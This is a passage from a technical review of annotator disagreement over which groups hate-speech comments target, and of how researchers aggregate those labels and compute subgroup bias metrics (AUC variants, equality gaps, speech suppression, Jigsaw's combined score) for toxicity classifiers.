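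Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. In posts about women and LGBTQ, Jewish and Black people, non-members were more likely to see harm that members did not. In posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that members saw.

Chance must also account for some of the 27.5%. Agreement coefficients in this study were low, from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ people to 0.47 for posts about women. If raters agreed as little on whether a post was toxic, two randomly drawn groups of three would disagree on very roughly 18% to 26% of the posts. The total is therefore weak evidence about the effect of identity. The consistent direction of the disagreements for some groups is better evidence, because chance would push the ratings both ways.

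Other work also finds real but modest effects. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, analysed 44,813 ratings of comments about people of colour from Measuring Hate Speech. They found that white raters and raters of colour responded to different language, but the difference explained only 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for the language and a small average gap between the two groups, or less than 1% of all the variation in the scores.

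Broad categories also hide differences within groups, as *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues in a study of reclaimed slurs. Barbarestani's experts disagreed about a post title that combined an anti-gay slur with "pride month", since the writer might have been insulting gay people or celebrating as one of them. Gay annotators may also disagree about which was meant. In a study of novice annotators, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) linked judgements to beliefs about a group rather than membership in it. Annotators who saw a group as competent were more sensitive to hate speech against it and disagreed less about that speech.

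### When annotators think about their own experience

Munir and colleagues did ask annotators about the target. They had 104 people label posts about immigration, religion or gender that could pass as ordinary opinion. Before labelling, 60 of them read a short story about a local dispute and answered a chatbot's questions about their own lives. The software turned each person's answers into a short personal narrative, which they could reread while labelling. The other 44 went straight to the labelling.

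The people who had reflected on their experience rated the posts as more harmful, at 3.12 on a five-point scale compared with 2.78. They also agreed with each other slightly less, with an alpha of 0.07 compared with 0.11. Both alphas are close to chance because the researchers had chosen posts that people from different backgrounds would read differently.

The share of answers in which people labelled a post as targeting no one fell from 15.0% to 9.3%, while the share in which they named multiple overlapping groups rose from 17.7% to 23.8%. Reflection may therefore lead people to notice targets they would otherwise miss, but the evidence is weak. Each person labelled ten posts, and the difference was not significant when the researchers compared people rather than single answers (p = 0.38). Taking part in a study about lived experience may also have prompted people to look for targets. Finding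 the same effect with more participants and real comments would be much more convincing.

Having relevant experience did not have the same effect as thinking about it. People selected for their experience, such as migrants in the immigration group, found the posts more relevant to their own lives than others did, but did not rate them as more harmful.

### How much of the disagreement groups can explain

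Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, tested whether social groups could explain why ratings split into two camps. They used a measure of polarization that is high when ratings form separate clusters, such as many 1s and many 5s. For each comment, they looked for any group of at least three raters who were not split among themselves. With five raters, there are only 16 possible groups to check.

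In two datasets where most comments had five or six raters, no trait, recorded or unrecorded, could divide the raters of some comments into camps that agreed internally. In two other datasets, where about 70 or more people rated each chatbot conversation, the researchers always found a group that agreed internally. This doesn't establish that identity explains the disagreements there, because it is easy to find three people who agree among 70.

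Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that patterns of polarization were related to race and gender across several datasets. The direction of these results is uncertain, because their formula gives a positive score to a group that is split internally, but they describe that score as negative. They estimate that the results become reasonably stable at about 20 raters per comment. Civil Comments has about six identity raters per comment, and most comments in Measuring Hate Speech have three or four. Applying their method to the target answers in these datasets would therefore not reliably show which groups were behind a split on a single comment.

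For many datasets, researchers cannot check whether disagreement about the target is related to annotators' demographics. The survey *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) found that more than half of the hate speech datasets it covers report nothing about their annotators' demographics, and only six mention sexual orientation.

### Error or information?

Researchers have long treated disagreement as error, assuming that each comment has a correct label that training annotators or taking a majority vote should recover. According to the same survey, 48 datasets use a simple majority to settle disagreements, 27 use additional annotators, and nine discard the disputed comments. Discarding them is risky for target labels because annotators agree less often on indirect references, so the remaining comments will tend to name a group outright.

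The opposing view, often called perspectivism, holds that people with different experiences can give different answers that are all legitimate, so a dataset should keep them. Supporters point to signs that disagreement does not come from carelessness. In HateXplain, annotators had to highlight the words that justified their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between these highlights was 0.59 for annotators who chose different labels and 0.57 for those who chose the same label. Annotators who disagreed seem to have noticed the same things but drawn the line between offensive and hateful speech in different places. This evidence is about judgments of harm, though, and annotators can disagree about the target because one of them overlooks a coded reference.

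Schouten and colleagues offer more direct evidence about targets from a review of 47 English comments, in which they asked annotators to explain their disagreements. The three annotators had agreed on whom the implication was about in 32 comments. Of the other 15, about three came from mistakes, five from answers that were all correct, and six from different but defensible readings, while one remained unresolved. Mistakes therefore explain only a minority of these cases, though the sample is small and annotators may be generous when they judge their own disagreements.

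Which view fits depends largely on the question annotators are asked. If they have to say which groups a comment mentions, there is usually a correct answer. The post about praying five times a day refers to Muslims whether or not an annotator realises it, and keeping the wrong answers as valid perspectives would only make the label worse. Whether the post attacks Muslims, however, depends on how readers weigh its tone and purpose. The survey makes a similar distinction, treating a single label as appropriate when guidelines aim for one shared interpretation but not when they are meant to capture the range of opinions.

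Instructions help most when annotators understand a comment but not the form. The table sets out what would help with each cause.

| Cause | What would reduce disagreement | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Missing conversation | Showing the headline, earlier comments and links | Comments that stay unclear in their thread |
| Coded words | A glossary, or annotators who know the slang | Words that also have an ordinary meaning |
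| Overlapping categories | A rule to tick every group that fits, or merged categories | Little, but merging loses detail |
| "Other" and free text | More named options and a standard list of group names | Groups that nobody anticipated |
| When criticism becomes an attack | A written rule, such as separating beliefs from the people who hold them | Annotators apply the rule but may think it wrong |
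| Sarcasm and unclear intent | Context, in some cases | Much of the disagreement |

Careful instructions don't always produce high agreement. The two annotators of the Fox News comments discussed the task and practised before they started, and reached a kappa of 0.98 on whether comments were hateful. Parent's five annotators refined their guidelines over several rounds and reached 0.54. The Fox News annotators had the news story and the thread, which may have helped, and two people can settle on a shared reading more easily than five. Their high kappa may also reflect how thoroughly they had adopted each other's judgement, and a third person with different views might have disagreed with both.

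## From annotators' answers to a targeting score

An audit needs to combine several raters' answers into one value for each comment and group. The usual method is to take the share of raters who chose the group, as in the identity values of Civil Comments. Researchers can compute the same share for Measuring Hate Speech from the individual answers. The share looks like a measurement on a scale from 0 to 1, but it often comes from only a few raters.

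### A small sample of raters

Four raters allow only five scores: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Ten raters allow eleven.

The score also depends on which raters label the comment. Suppose 40% of all possible raters would choose "Muslim" for a comment, so it should fall below a membership cutoff of 0.5. If four randomly chosen raters label it independently, the chance that none chooses Muslim is 0.6⁴, or 0.13, and the chance that exactly one does is 4 × 0.4 × 0.6³, or 0.35. The other 52% of the time, at least two choose Muslim and the comment reaches the cutoff. With ten raters, it reaches the cutoff 37% of the time.

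The chance doesn't fall steadily as raters are added, because a tie is possible only with an even number of them.

| Raters | Votes needed to reach 0.5 | Chance that the comment reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.37 |

If the auditor required more than half of the votes, ties would no longer count, and the chance with four raters would drop from 0.52 to 0.18. The number of identity raters in Civil Comments varies, so a cutoff of 0.5 is stricter for some comments than for others.

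A score of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of how a larger pool of raters would have answered. When two of four raters choose a group, the 95% confidence interval for the share among all raters runs from 7% to 93%. For five of ten, it runs from 19% to 81%. Sachdeva et al. found that the shares in Measuring Hate Speech cluster at 0 and 1 for every identity category, although a sizeable number fall in between. Sampling error matters most for the comments in between, because their labels depend on where the cutoff is set.

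### What a score of 0.5 can mean

Even with hundreds of raters, a score of 0.5 would be hard to interpret. Half the raters might choose "Christian" for an insult to a Christian councillor because it's unclear whether the comment attacks him for his faith. Half might miss the reference to Muslims in a post about praying five times a day. A comment that names Muslims outright could also get 0.5 if half its raters answered without reading it.

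Overlapping categories can also split the vote. If two of four raters put a comment about Latino immigrants under race and the other two put it under national origin, each category gets 0.5.

The score measures how widely raters agree that the group belongs on the label, so a high score doesn't mean strong targeting either. The message of support to the LGBT community, for example, has a score of 0.8 for gay or lesbian people.

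Kennedy and colleagues tested a similar shortcut for hatefulness by comparing the share of raters who called a comment hate speech with a score that combined answers to ten survey questions. The correlation was 0.60, so the share accounted for 36% of the variation in the combined score. The share of votes is a rough guide to how hateful a comment is, and it may be no better for the strength of targeting. Nobody can run the same comparison for targeting, because Measuring Hate Speech includes only one question about it.

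### Any vote, majority or supermajority

Many researchers turn the share into a yes or a no. The most inclusive rule assigns a comment to a group if any rater chose the group, and stricter rules require at least half of the raters, more than half, or a larger majority such as 75%. The table gives the chance that a comment passes each rule, depending on the share of all possible raters who would choose the group.

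| Rule | 10% would choose it: 4 raters | 10 raters | 40% would choose it: 4 raters | 10 raters | 80% would choose it: 4 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any vote | 34% | 65% | 87% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| At least half | 5% | 0.2% | 52% | 37% | 97% | 99% |
| More than half | 0.4% | Under 0.1% | 18% | 17% | 82% | 97% |
| At least 75% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% | 18% | 1% | 82% | 68% |

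If one rater's vote is enough to label a comment as targeting a group, the label can capture an indirect reference that only one rater understood. But it will also include every accidental click, and this problem grows with the number of raters. A comment that only a tenth of people would connect with the group gets the label 34% of the time with four raters and 65% of the time with ten.

Majority rules are more common, but researchers don't always make clear how they treat ties. Sachdeva et al. describe their rule as majority voting, yet count a comment as targeting a group if 50% or more of its annotators chose that group. With four raters, two votes are enough. Requiring more than half would take three votes, the same as a 75% threshold.

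Requiring a supermajority of annotators to agree on the target gives cleaner groups of comments but discards many comments. For *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol kept only comments with at least four raters, of whom at least 75% agreed on a single target, which left 5,990 of the corpus's 50,070 comments. This suits their purpose of testing whether language models judge hatefulness differently depending on the target. But the rule tends to exclude comments that are about two groups or refer to a group indirectly, so an audit using it would mostly test a moderation system on comments with one obvious target.

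### Keeping the share

Soft labels keep the share itself, so there is no need to choose a rule. The comment "Continue to stand strong LGBT community" would count as 0.8 of a comment about gay or lesbian people and 0.3 of a comment about transgender people. Sampling errors in individual scores tend to cancel out over many comments. If an auditor has 100 comments, each with four raters and a true share of 40%, a cutoff of 0.5 puts about 52 in the subgroup, while the soft labels add up to about 40.

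That total is only as meaningful as the shares it adds up. If half the raters miss the reference to Muslims in the post about prayer, the post counts as half a comment about Muslims, even though it is entirely about them.

Sachdeva and colleagues trained models on both kinds of label to predict the target of a comment. They tested every model against majority-vote labels, using F1 at a threshold of 0.5 and the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds. For the language model BERT, soft labels raised the area from 0.667 to 0.681 but lowered F1 from 0.610 to 0.594. These changes are small and in opposite directions, so they give little reason to prefer either kind of label. The test may also be unfair to soft labels, since the majority vote discards the information that they preserve.

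### Dropping raters

Researchers can also try to improve the score by removing unreliable raters before they calculate it. Every batch in Measuring Hate Speech contained six comments that the researchers knew referred to an identity group, so a careful rater should have ticked a group for at least six of the 26 comments. Kennedy and colleagues expected raters to tick a group for about 18. Raters fell into two clusters, one around 19 comments and the other around one. Kennedy and colleagues dropped anyone who ticked a group for fewer than 20% of the batch, which means five comments or fewer.

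Kennedy and colleagues also checked how well each rater's answers fitted the statistical model behind the hate speech score. They used a measure called infit, which has an expected value of 1. High values indicate erratic answers, and low values indicate suspiciously regular ones, such as choosing the same option repeatedly. They kept raters with values between 0.37 and 1.9. Together the two checks removed about a quarter of the raters and left 8,472.

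The corpus also lost a fifth of its comments. If the checks had removed 24% of raters at random, a comment with four raters would have lost all of them only about 0.3% of the time, so something else probably contributed. Accounts of the filter differ. Kennedy and colleagues report that further checks, on things such as speed and location, left 7,619 raters, while Sachdeva et al. include those checks among the ones that left 8,472.

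The cluster of people who ticked a group for only one comment in 26 is good evidence of carelessness, because "none of the above" was the fastest way through the survey. But the filter may also remove careful annotators. Someone who took "directed at" to mean "attacking" would leave supportive comments without a target, and someone unfamiliar with American slang would miss coded references. Either could fall below the limit if their batch contained few obvious attacks.

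The rule also removes raters who tick too few groups but not those who tick too many, which pushes scores up. If six of ten raters choose a group and the filter removes two of the other four, the score rises from 0.6 to 0.75.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested several filters that judge people by their labels alone, on tasks where opinions differ. Most careless annotators gave answers distributed much like those of good annotators. Those the filters could reliably catch tended to follow a fixed pattern and were often less random than honest annotators. Under most methods, removing more people reduced the range of opinions without catching careless annotators more accurately. The filters worked best when they removed very few people, so the loss of a quarter of the raters in Measuring Hate Speech looks high. But the check on target labels has a stronger basis than those filters,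 because it tests raters on comments whose content the researchers already knew.

### Estimating how reliable each rater is

A model can give less weight to weak raters' answers instead of dropping those raters. The standard method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). Dawid and Skene wanted to combine patient histories taken by several doctors when nobody knew the true answers. For a target label, their model assumes that each comment either refers to the group or doesn't. Each rater has two rates: how often they choose the group when the comment refers to it, and how often they choose it when it doesn't.

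If those rates were known, the rest would be simple probability. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), give a worked example that translates easily into a question about Muslims. Suppose 20% of comments refer to Muslims and three raters have these rates:

| Rater | Chooses "Muslim" when the comment refers to Muslims | Chooses "Muslim" when it doesn't | Answer for this comment |
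|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Yes |
| B | 65% | 30% | Yes |
| C | 90% | 20% | No |

The majority says yes. To find the probability that the comment refers to Muslims, the model multiplies the share of such comments by the chance of each rater's answer, then does the same for the other possibility:

- Refers to Muslims: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- Doesn't: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

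The first number is 11% of the total, so the probability that the comment refers to Muslims is 11%. This is partly because such comments are rare in the example, but even if they made up half of the data, the probability would be only 34%, because raters A and B often choose the group wrongly and C seldom misses a real reference.

In practice nobody knows the rates, so the method estimates them and the labels together:

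1. Start with a guess for each comment, such as the share of raters who chose the group.
2. Treat those guesses as probabilities and estimate each rater's two rates from them, along with the overall share of comments about the group.
3. Use the new rates to recalculate the probability for each comment, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 2, a comment can count partly as a reference to the group and partly as a non-reference. Suppose a rater judged three comments with current probabilities of 1, 0.75 and 0.25, and chose the group for the first two. The comments add up to 2 references, and the rater identified 1.75 of them, or 87.5%. They also add up to 1 non-reference, of which the rater wrongly marked 0.25 as a reference, or 25%. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", and later versions such as *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018)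 are meant to be faster.

The model handles some kinds of unreliable rater well. If someone chooses a group equally often whether or not a comment refers to it, their answer multiplies the probabilities of both possibilities by the same number, so it has no effect. Someone who often misses references but rarely invents one is still useful, because a yes from that person is strong evidence.

The assumptions fit target labels less well. The model treats raters' answers as independent once the true label is fixed, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) sets out. But the ten Civil Comments raters who didn't connect gender dysphoria with transgender people shared a gap in knowledge, and the model would count their agreement as strong evidence that the comment wasn't about LGBT people. The model also ignores how hard each comment is, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator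 ordinal data* (2013) points out, so it gives a rater the same chance of spotting the word "Muslims" as of spotting a reference to praying five times a day.

It is also hard to estimate how often a rater misses references to a rare group. A Measuring Hate Speech rater read 26 comments, so if 5% of comments concerned disability, that person would have seen one or two, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

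The output also means something different from a share of raters. A value of 0.9 is the probability the model assigns to the comment referring to the group, assuming there is one right answer. If people reasonably disagree about whether an insult concerns a councillor's religion, the model will still treat one side as mistaken. *NUTMEG* (2025) showed on simulated data that models of this general type can make careful raters look unreliable when subgroups systematically disagree. Its own model is designed to separate such disagreement from carelessness, but it needs enough raters from the minority subgroup on each comment, which is difficult with only three or four raters per comment.

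### Scores from a classifier

A classifier can supply targeting scores for comments that nobody has labelled. Sachdeva and colleagues trained theirs on the share of raters who chose each category, to estimate that share for new comments. Its training labels were coarse, such as two votes out of four, and left out references that raters missed, so an estimate such as 0.47 can look more precise than it is.

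Sachdeva and colleagues assigned a category when the model's score was at least 0.5. The model missed targets more often than it added wrong ones, so its precision (the share of assigned comments that belong to the category) was generally higher than its recall (the share of the category's comments that it finds). One likely cause is the treatment of ties. If a 2–2 split counts as a yes in the test labels, a model can correctly predict that about half the raters will choose the category and still often score such comments just below 0.5. Lowering the threshold would recover some of these comments but also add more wrong assignments.

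Results for rare categories were also weaker in the area under the precision–recall curve, which was above 0.80 for gender, race, sexual orientation and religion, above 0.60 for politics and disability, but below 0.30 for age. ROC AUC was above 0.90 for all seven. ROC AUC is the chance that a comment in the category scores higher than one outside it, and it can be high for a rare category even when most of the comments assigned to that category don't belong there. Suppose 200 of 10,000 comments concern age, and a model finds 160 of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It would wrongly flag 490 comments, so only about a quarter of the comments it assigned to age would belong there.

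The model did worse on the narrower groups that auditors usually compare. Its F1 score was 0.72 for comments about Black people and about 0.65 for comments about women. It did poorly on Middle Eastern people, Pacific Islanders and Native Americans, who had few examples. It did much better on transgender people than on men, although the two groups were about equally common in the data, so frequency was not the only factor. References to transgender people probably use more distinctive words.

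In 2025, Atil and colleagues tested newer predictors on 982 texts from TRuST, using its 24 targets. They trained BERT on their students' labels and prompted several large language models. They then repeated the test with eight broad categories.

| Model | 24 targets: accuracy | 24 targets: F1 | Broad categories: accuracy | Broad categories: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the labels | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
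| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

GPT-4o almost matched BERT on the detailed targets without any training on the labels. Oddly, the language models did worse with fewer, broader categories. This may be partly because the scheme places refugees and people from the Middle East under "other" rather than ethnicity, so a model could identify the group correctly and still choose the wrong category.

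These figures are weak evidence about groups with few texts, since the test set had only nine texts about men and eight about Chinese people. A language model wrote about 40% of the texts, and accuracy was 20% higher on those than on texts by people, so accuracy on real comments alone would be lower. The language models are also old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may do better.

The TRuST dataset already includes predicted targets. Atil and colleagues used their BERT model to label about 287,000 of its 298,000 texts, so an auditor who takes groups from the full dataset relies on a classifier for 96% of the texts.

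### A scale for targeting

Sachdeva and colleagues suggest replacing the single yes-or-no question with a proper measurement scale for targeting, like the one that Measuring Hate Speech has for hatefulness. That scale uses a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that separates the difficulty of exam questions from the ability of the students. It places each comment, question and rater on the same scale. For a yes-or-no question, leaving out some detail:

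log-odds of a yes = comment's position − question's difficulty − rater's strictness

Suppose a comment has a position of 1 and a question has a difficulty of 0.5. A rater with a strictness of 0 has log-odds of 0.5, a 62% chance of saying yes. A rater with a strictness of 1 has log-odds of −0.5, a 38% chance. The model accounts for this difference in strictness when it estimates the comment's position, whereas the share of yes votes would depend on which of them rated the comment.

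To build such a scale, researchers would need several questions about targeting, some more likely to get a yes than others. They might ask whether a comment mentions a group, whether it makes a claim about the group, and whether it singles people out for belonging to it. Sachdeva et al. considered a scale when they described the corpus but kept the yes-or-no question.

Nobody appears to have built a targeting scale since. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies Rasch models to nine language models, uses the same corpus but still measures hatefulness. All nine models rated comments targeting Muslims as more hateful than the human-based scale predicted, and most rated comments targeting gay people as less hateful. Language models that scored targeting might vary between groups too, so a targeting scale would need to be checked for each group.

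A single scale may not be enough, because a Rasch model assumes that all the questions measure one underlying quality. A friendly comment about a Muslim neighbour mentions the group openly without attacking it, while a coded attack is hostile to a group without openly mentioning it. Researchers would probably need one scale for how clearly a comment refers to a group and another for how hostile it is to that group.

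## The bias metrics computed for each group

Once an auditor has chosen a membership cutoff, every comment is either in a group's subgroup or in the background. The toxicity labels split each of these in two, making four sets. Most bias metrics compare two of these sets, and they differ mainly in which two they compare. The table shows the sets for one group, with invented classifier scores for three comments in each.

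| | Acceptable | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.05, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Subgroup | 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.85, 0.95 |

### Three versions of AUC

For a toxicity classifier, ROC AUC (AUC for short) is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random acceptable one. It equals the share of all pairs of one toxic and one acceptable comment that the classifier puts in the right order, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two kinds perfectly, and random scores would give about 0.5. AUC stands for "area under the curve" because it is also the area under a plot of the share of toxic comments caught against the false positive rate at every threshold.

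Borkan and colleagues proposed three metrics, each an ordinary AUC computed on part of the data. In the metrics' names, "positive" means toxic and "negative" means acceptable.

- Subgroup AUC compares the toxic and acceptable comments in the subgroup. It is low when the classifier has trouble telling them apart.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments in the background with acceptable comments in the subgroup. It is low when acceptable comments about the group score as high as toxic comments about other things, which leads to false positives.
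- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares acceptable comments in the background with toxic comments in the subgroup. It is low when toxic comments about the group score as low as ordinary comments, which leads to false negatives.

For BPSN AUC in the table, the toxic background scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the acceptable subgroup scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, which gives nine pairs. The comments at 0.1 and 0.3 score below all three toxic comments, so those six pairs are correct. The comment at 0.8 scores below only the toxic comment at 0.9, which adds one correct pair. BPSN AUC is therefore 7/9, or 0.78. The same counting gives a Subgroup AUC of 8/9, or 0.89, and a BNSP AUC of 1. A low BPSN AUC with a high BNSP AUC usually indicates over-moderation.

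None of the three metrics depends on the proportion of a group's comments that are toxic, because each is a share of pairs. This matters for Civil Comments, where that proportion varies widely between groups. An earlier metric from Jigsaw's researchers changed with the proportion, which is one reason they replaced it.

An AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss a bias that matters in practice. Suppose acceptable background comments all score below 0.3, acceptable comments about one group all score 0.55, and all toxic comments score 0.6 or more. Every toxic comment scores higher than every acceptable one, so all three AUCs are 1. A site that flags comments scoring above 0.5 would still flag every acceptable comment about the group and no other acceptable comment.

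### The average equality gap

Borkan and colleagues added two metrics that can detect this kind of shift because they compare subgroup comments with background comments that have the same label, acceptable or toxic. The negative average equality gap (negative AEG) is the chance that a random acceptable comment from the subgroup scores higher than a random acceptable comment from the background, minus 0.5. In the table, the subgroup comment scores higher in six of nine pairs, so the negative AEG is 0.67 − 0.5, or 0.17. The positive AEG is the same measure for toxic comments, and here it is 5/9 − 0.5, or 0.06.

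Both gaps range from −0.5 to 0.5. Zero means that neither set tends to score higher, and a positive value means that the classifier tends to give comments about the group higher scores. In the example where acceptable comments about the group all scored 0.55, the negative AEG is 0.5, the maximum.

Borkan and colleagues also define the gap as an area between two curves and call the two definitions equivalent, but the area formula as printed gives the opposite sign. Their results follow the definition above. Anyone who codes the metric from the area formula would report bias in the wrong direction.

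They tested the metrics on simulated scores with known faults:

| Simulated fault in the subgroup's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly too high | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Much too high | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Much too low | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Toxic and acceptable comments too close together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
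| Too spread out, but toxic and acceptable still separate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Too spread out, and toxic and acceptable overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

None of the five metrics detects the fifth fault, and Borkan and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether it counts as bias. The first two rows show that the gaps barely distinguish a slight shift from a large one, because a slight shift already produces 0.42 and leaves little room for a higher value.

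The AUCs have a different weakness. The models that do best on them can still tend to score acceptable comments about a group as more toxic than acceptable background comments. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021) showed this on Civil Comments in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*. They trained several toxicity models on a mixture of 5% human labels and 95% labels from other neural networks. Models that had a final round of training on the human labels alone had the highest overall AUC and the best Subgroup and BPSN AUCs averaged over 13 identity groups. But a model trained only on the small human-labelled set did best on negative AEG, and the differences were tiny. In every model, an acceptable comment about a group scored higher than an acceptable background comment about 68% of the time.

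A rise in Subgroup or BPSN AUC can therefore come from a classifier that has improved for everyone, with no change in how it treats the group. An auditor needs both kinds of metric because the gaps avoid this problem but don't measure how well the classifier performs overall. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a classifier that scores comments at random has a perfect negative AEG of 0.

### Two versions of Perspective

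Borkan and colleagues used the five metrics to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with the later, rebalanced one. Their first test used the 77,000 template sentences from Dixon and colleagues. In this test, the background for a word such as "gay" consists of the sentences with the other identity terms.

| Term | BPSN AUC, first model | BPSN AUC, later model | Negative AEG, first model | Negative AEG, later model |
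|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

A BPSN AUC of 0.43 is worse than chance, since it means that an acceptable sentence containing "homosexual" outscored a toxic sentence about another group 57% of the time. Subgroup AUC was 0.98 for both "homosexual" and "gay", so the model almost always ranked hostile sentences about gay people above friendly ones, but it scored both too high.

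The later model raised the BPSN AUC for "gay" to 0.84, but the word's negative AEG hardly changed. An acceptable sentence containing the word still scored higher than 97% of the acceptable sentences about other groups. It now scored lower than most toxic sentences, which helps a site with a high threshold more than one with a low threshold. Acceptable sentences containing "straight" had the opposite bias, scoring lower than those about other groups.

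The second test used real comments labelled by humans. Borkan and colleagues reported more bias on these than on the templates, with metrics that were lower and varied more between groups. The identities with the worst results on the templates also tended to have the worst results here. The bias towards toxicity was greatest for comments that mentioned Black, gay or lesbian, or Jewish people, and least for those that mentioned men, Christians or Asian people. The later model improved on short comments, except those about Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw's rebalancing had added no examples.

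Lower metrics alone are weak evidence of more bias, because almost any classifier will sort simple template sentences more easily than real comments, whichever group they concern. The variation between groups is better evidence, but it could partly reflect harder comments or less accurate labels for some groups. Borkan and colleagues also note that the real data may be noisier.

*Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (2024) applied these metrics to models trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what a model retains about any single example. Stricter privacy lowered BPSN and BNSP AUC for most groups. On the Jigsaw data, Subgroup and BPSN AUC were much lower for comments about white and Black people than for the other groups. On the Berkeley data, they were lowest for comments about men and women. A group's rank therefore depends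 on the dataset as well as the type of model.

### False positive rates and speech suppression

Once a site has chosen a decision threshold, the most direct measure of over-moderation is the group false positive rate, calculated only on comments about that group. In the invented example from the start, the system flagged 20% of the acceptable comments about gay people and 5% of all acceptable comments. An auditor can report this as a difference of 15 percentage points or a ratio of 4.

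Proebsting and colleagues use the ratio and call it speech suppression:

speech suppression for a group = group false positive rate / false positive rate for the whole dataset

A value of 1 means that acceptable comments about the group are wrongly flagged at the same rate as acceptable comments in the whole dataset. Proebsting and colleagues prefer a ratio because it shows disparities even when both rates are small. If a system wrongly flags 0.4% of acceptable comments about one group and 0.1% of acceptable comments overall, the difference is only 0.3 percentage points, but the ratio is 4. The ratio also lets them compare services that flag very different amounts. But a high ratio can come from very few comments. If the dataset has 1,000 acceptable comments about the group, a rate of 0.4% means only four were wrongly flagged.

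The denominator also includes the group's own errors, which pulls the ratio towards 1. In the example, the rate for acceptable comments that don't mention gay people was about 3.2%, so dividing by that rate would give 6.3 instead of 4. The effect grows with the group's size. If a group accounts for half of the acceptable comments, its ratio can't exceed 2, however high its error rate, so auditors should be careful when comparing ratios for large and small groups.

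Speech suppression excludes toxic comments, so a system could miss every attack on Muslims and still have a ratio of 1 for Muslims. Proebsting and colleagues chose this because they wanted to know whether acceptable speech gets through.

Some services return scores instead of yes-or-no flags. For these, Proebsting and colleagues take each acceptable text's highest score in any category, such as violence or hate, and divide the group's median by the median for all acceptable texts. This version needs no decision threshold, but the median barely reflects the highest scores, which cause the false positives. If 5% of the acceptable comments about a group scored 0.9 and the rest scored like other acceptable comments, the median would hardly change, but a site with a threshold of 0.8 would flag that entire 5%.

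### The Jigsaw competition's single score

Three AUCs for each of nine groups make 27 numbers, and a competition needs one number to rank its entrants. Jigsaw's formula, which Jain, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *MAFIA*, set out in full, takes three steps:

1. Calculate Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC for comments that mention men, women, gay or lesbian people, Christians, Jewish people, Muslims, Black people, white people, and people with a psychiatric or mental illness.
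2. Combine the nine values of each metric with a power mean.
3. Average the three power means and the overall AUC on the whole test set, with a weight of 0.25 each.

The power mean of N values m₁ to m_N is

M = ((m₁^p + m₂^p + … + m_N^p) / N)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average. The lower p is, the closer the power mean comes to the smallest value. Jigsaw used p = −5. If eight groups have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and the ninth has 0.75, the ordinary average is 0.928 and the power mean is 0.908. A small improvement for the ninth group then raises the power mean about four times as much as the same improvement for any other group. This gives competitors a reason to work on the worst group, but the power mean is still much closer to the eight higher AUCs than to the lowest one.

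Combining the metrics can also hide which fault a method has corrected. According to slides hosted by Data Council, Jain and colleagues started with BERT, the type of language model that the competition's winners used, and added components trained to reduce bias. The competition score rose from 0.88 to 0.89. The average BNSP AUC rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Subgroup AUC improved for all nine groups, but the average BPSN AUC stayed at 0.86. The method made toxic comments about the groups easier to tell from acceptable ones. However, it did little to solve the problem that had motivated the competition, which was that acceptable comments can look toxic because they mention a group.

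Transgender people are not among the nine groups, probably because they appear in too few comments. The counts in earlier sections imply only about 260 such comments in the release outside the training data. Because the group is left out, a team could raise its score without reducing errors on those comments.

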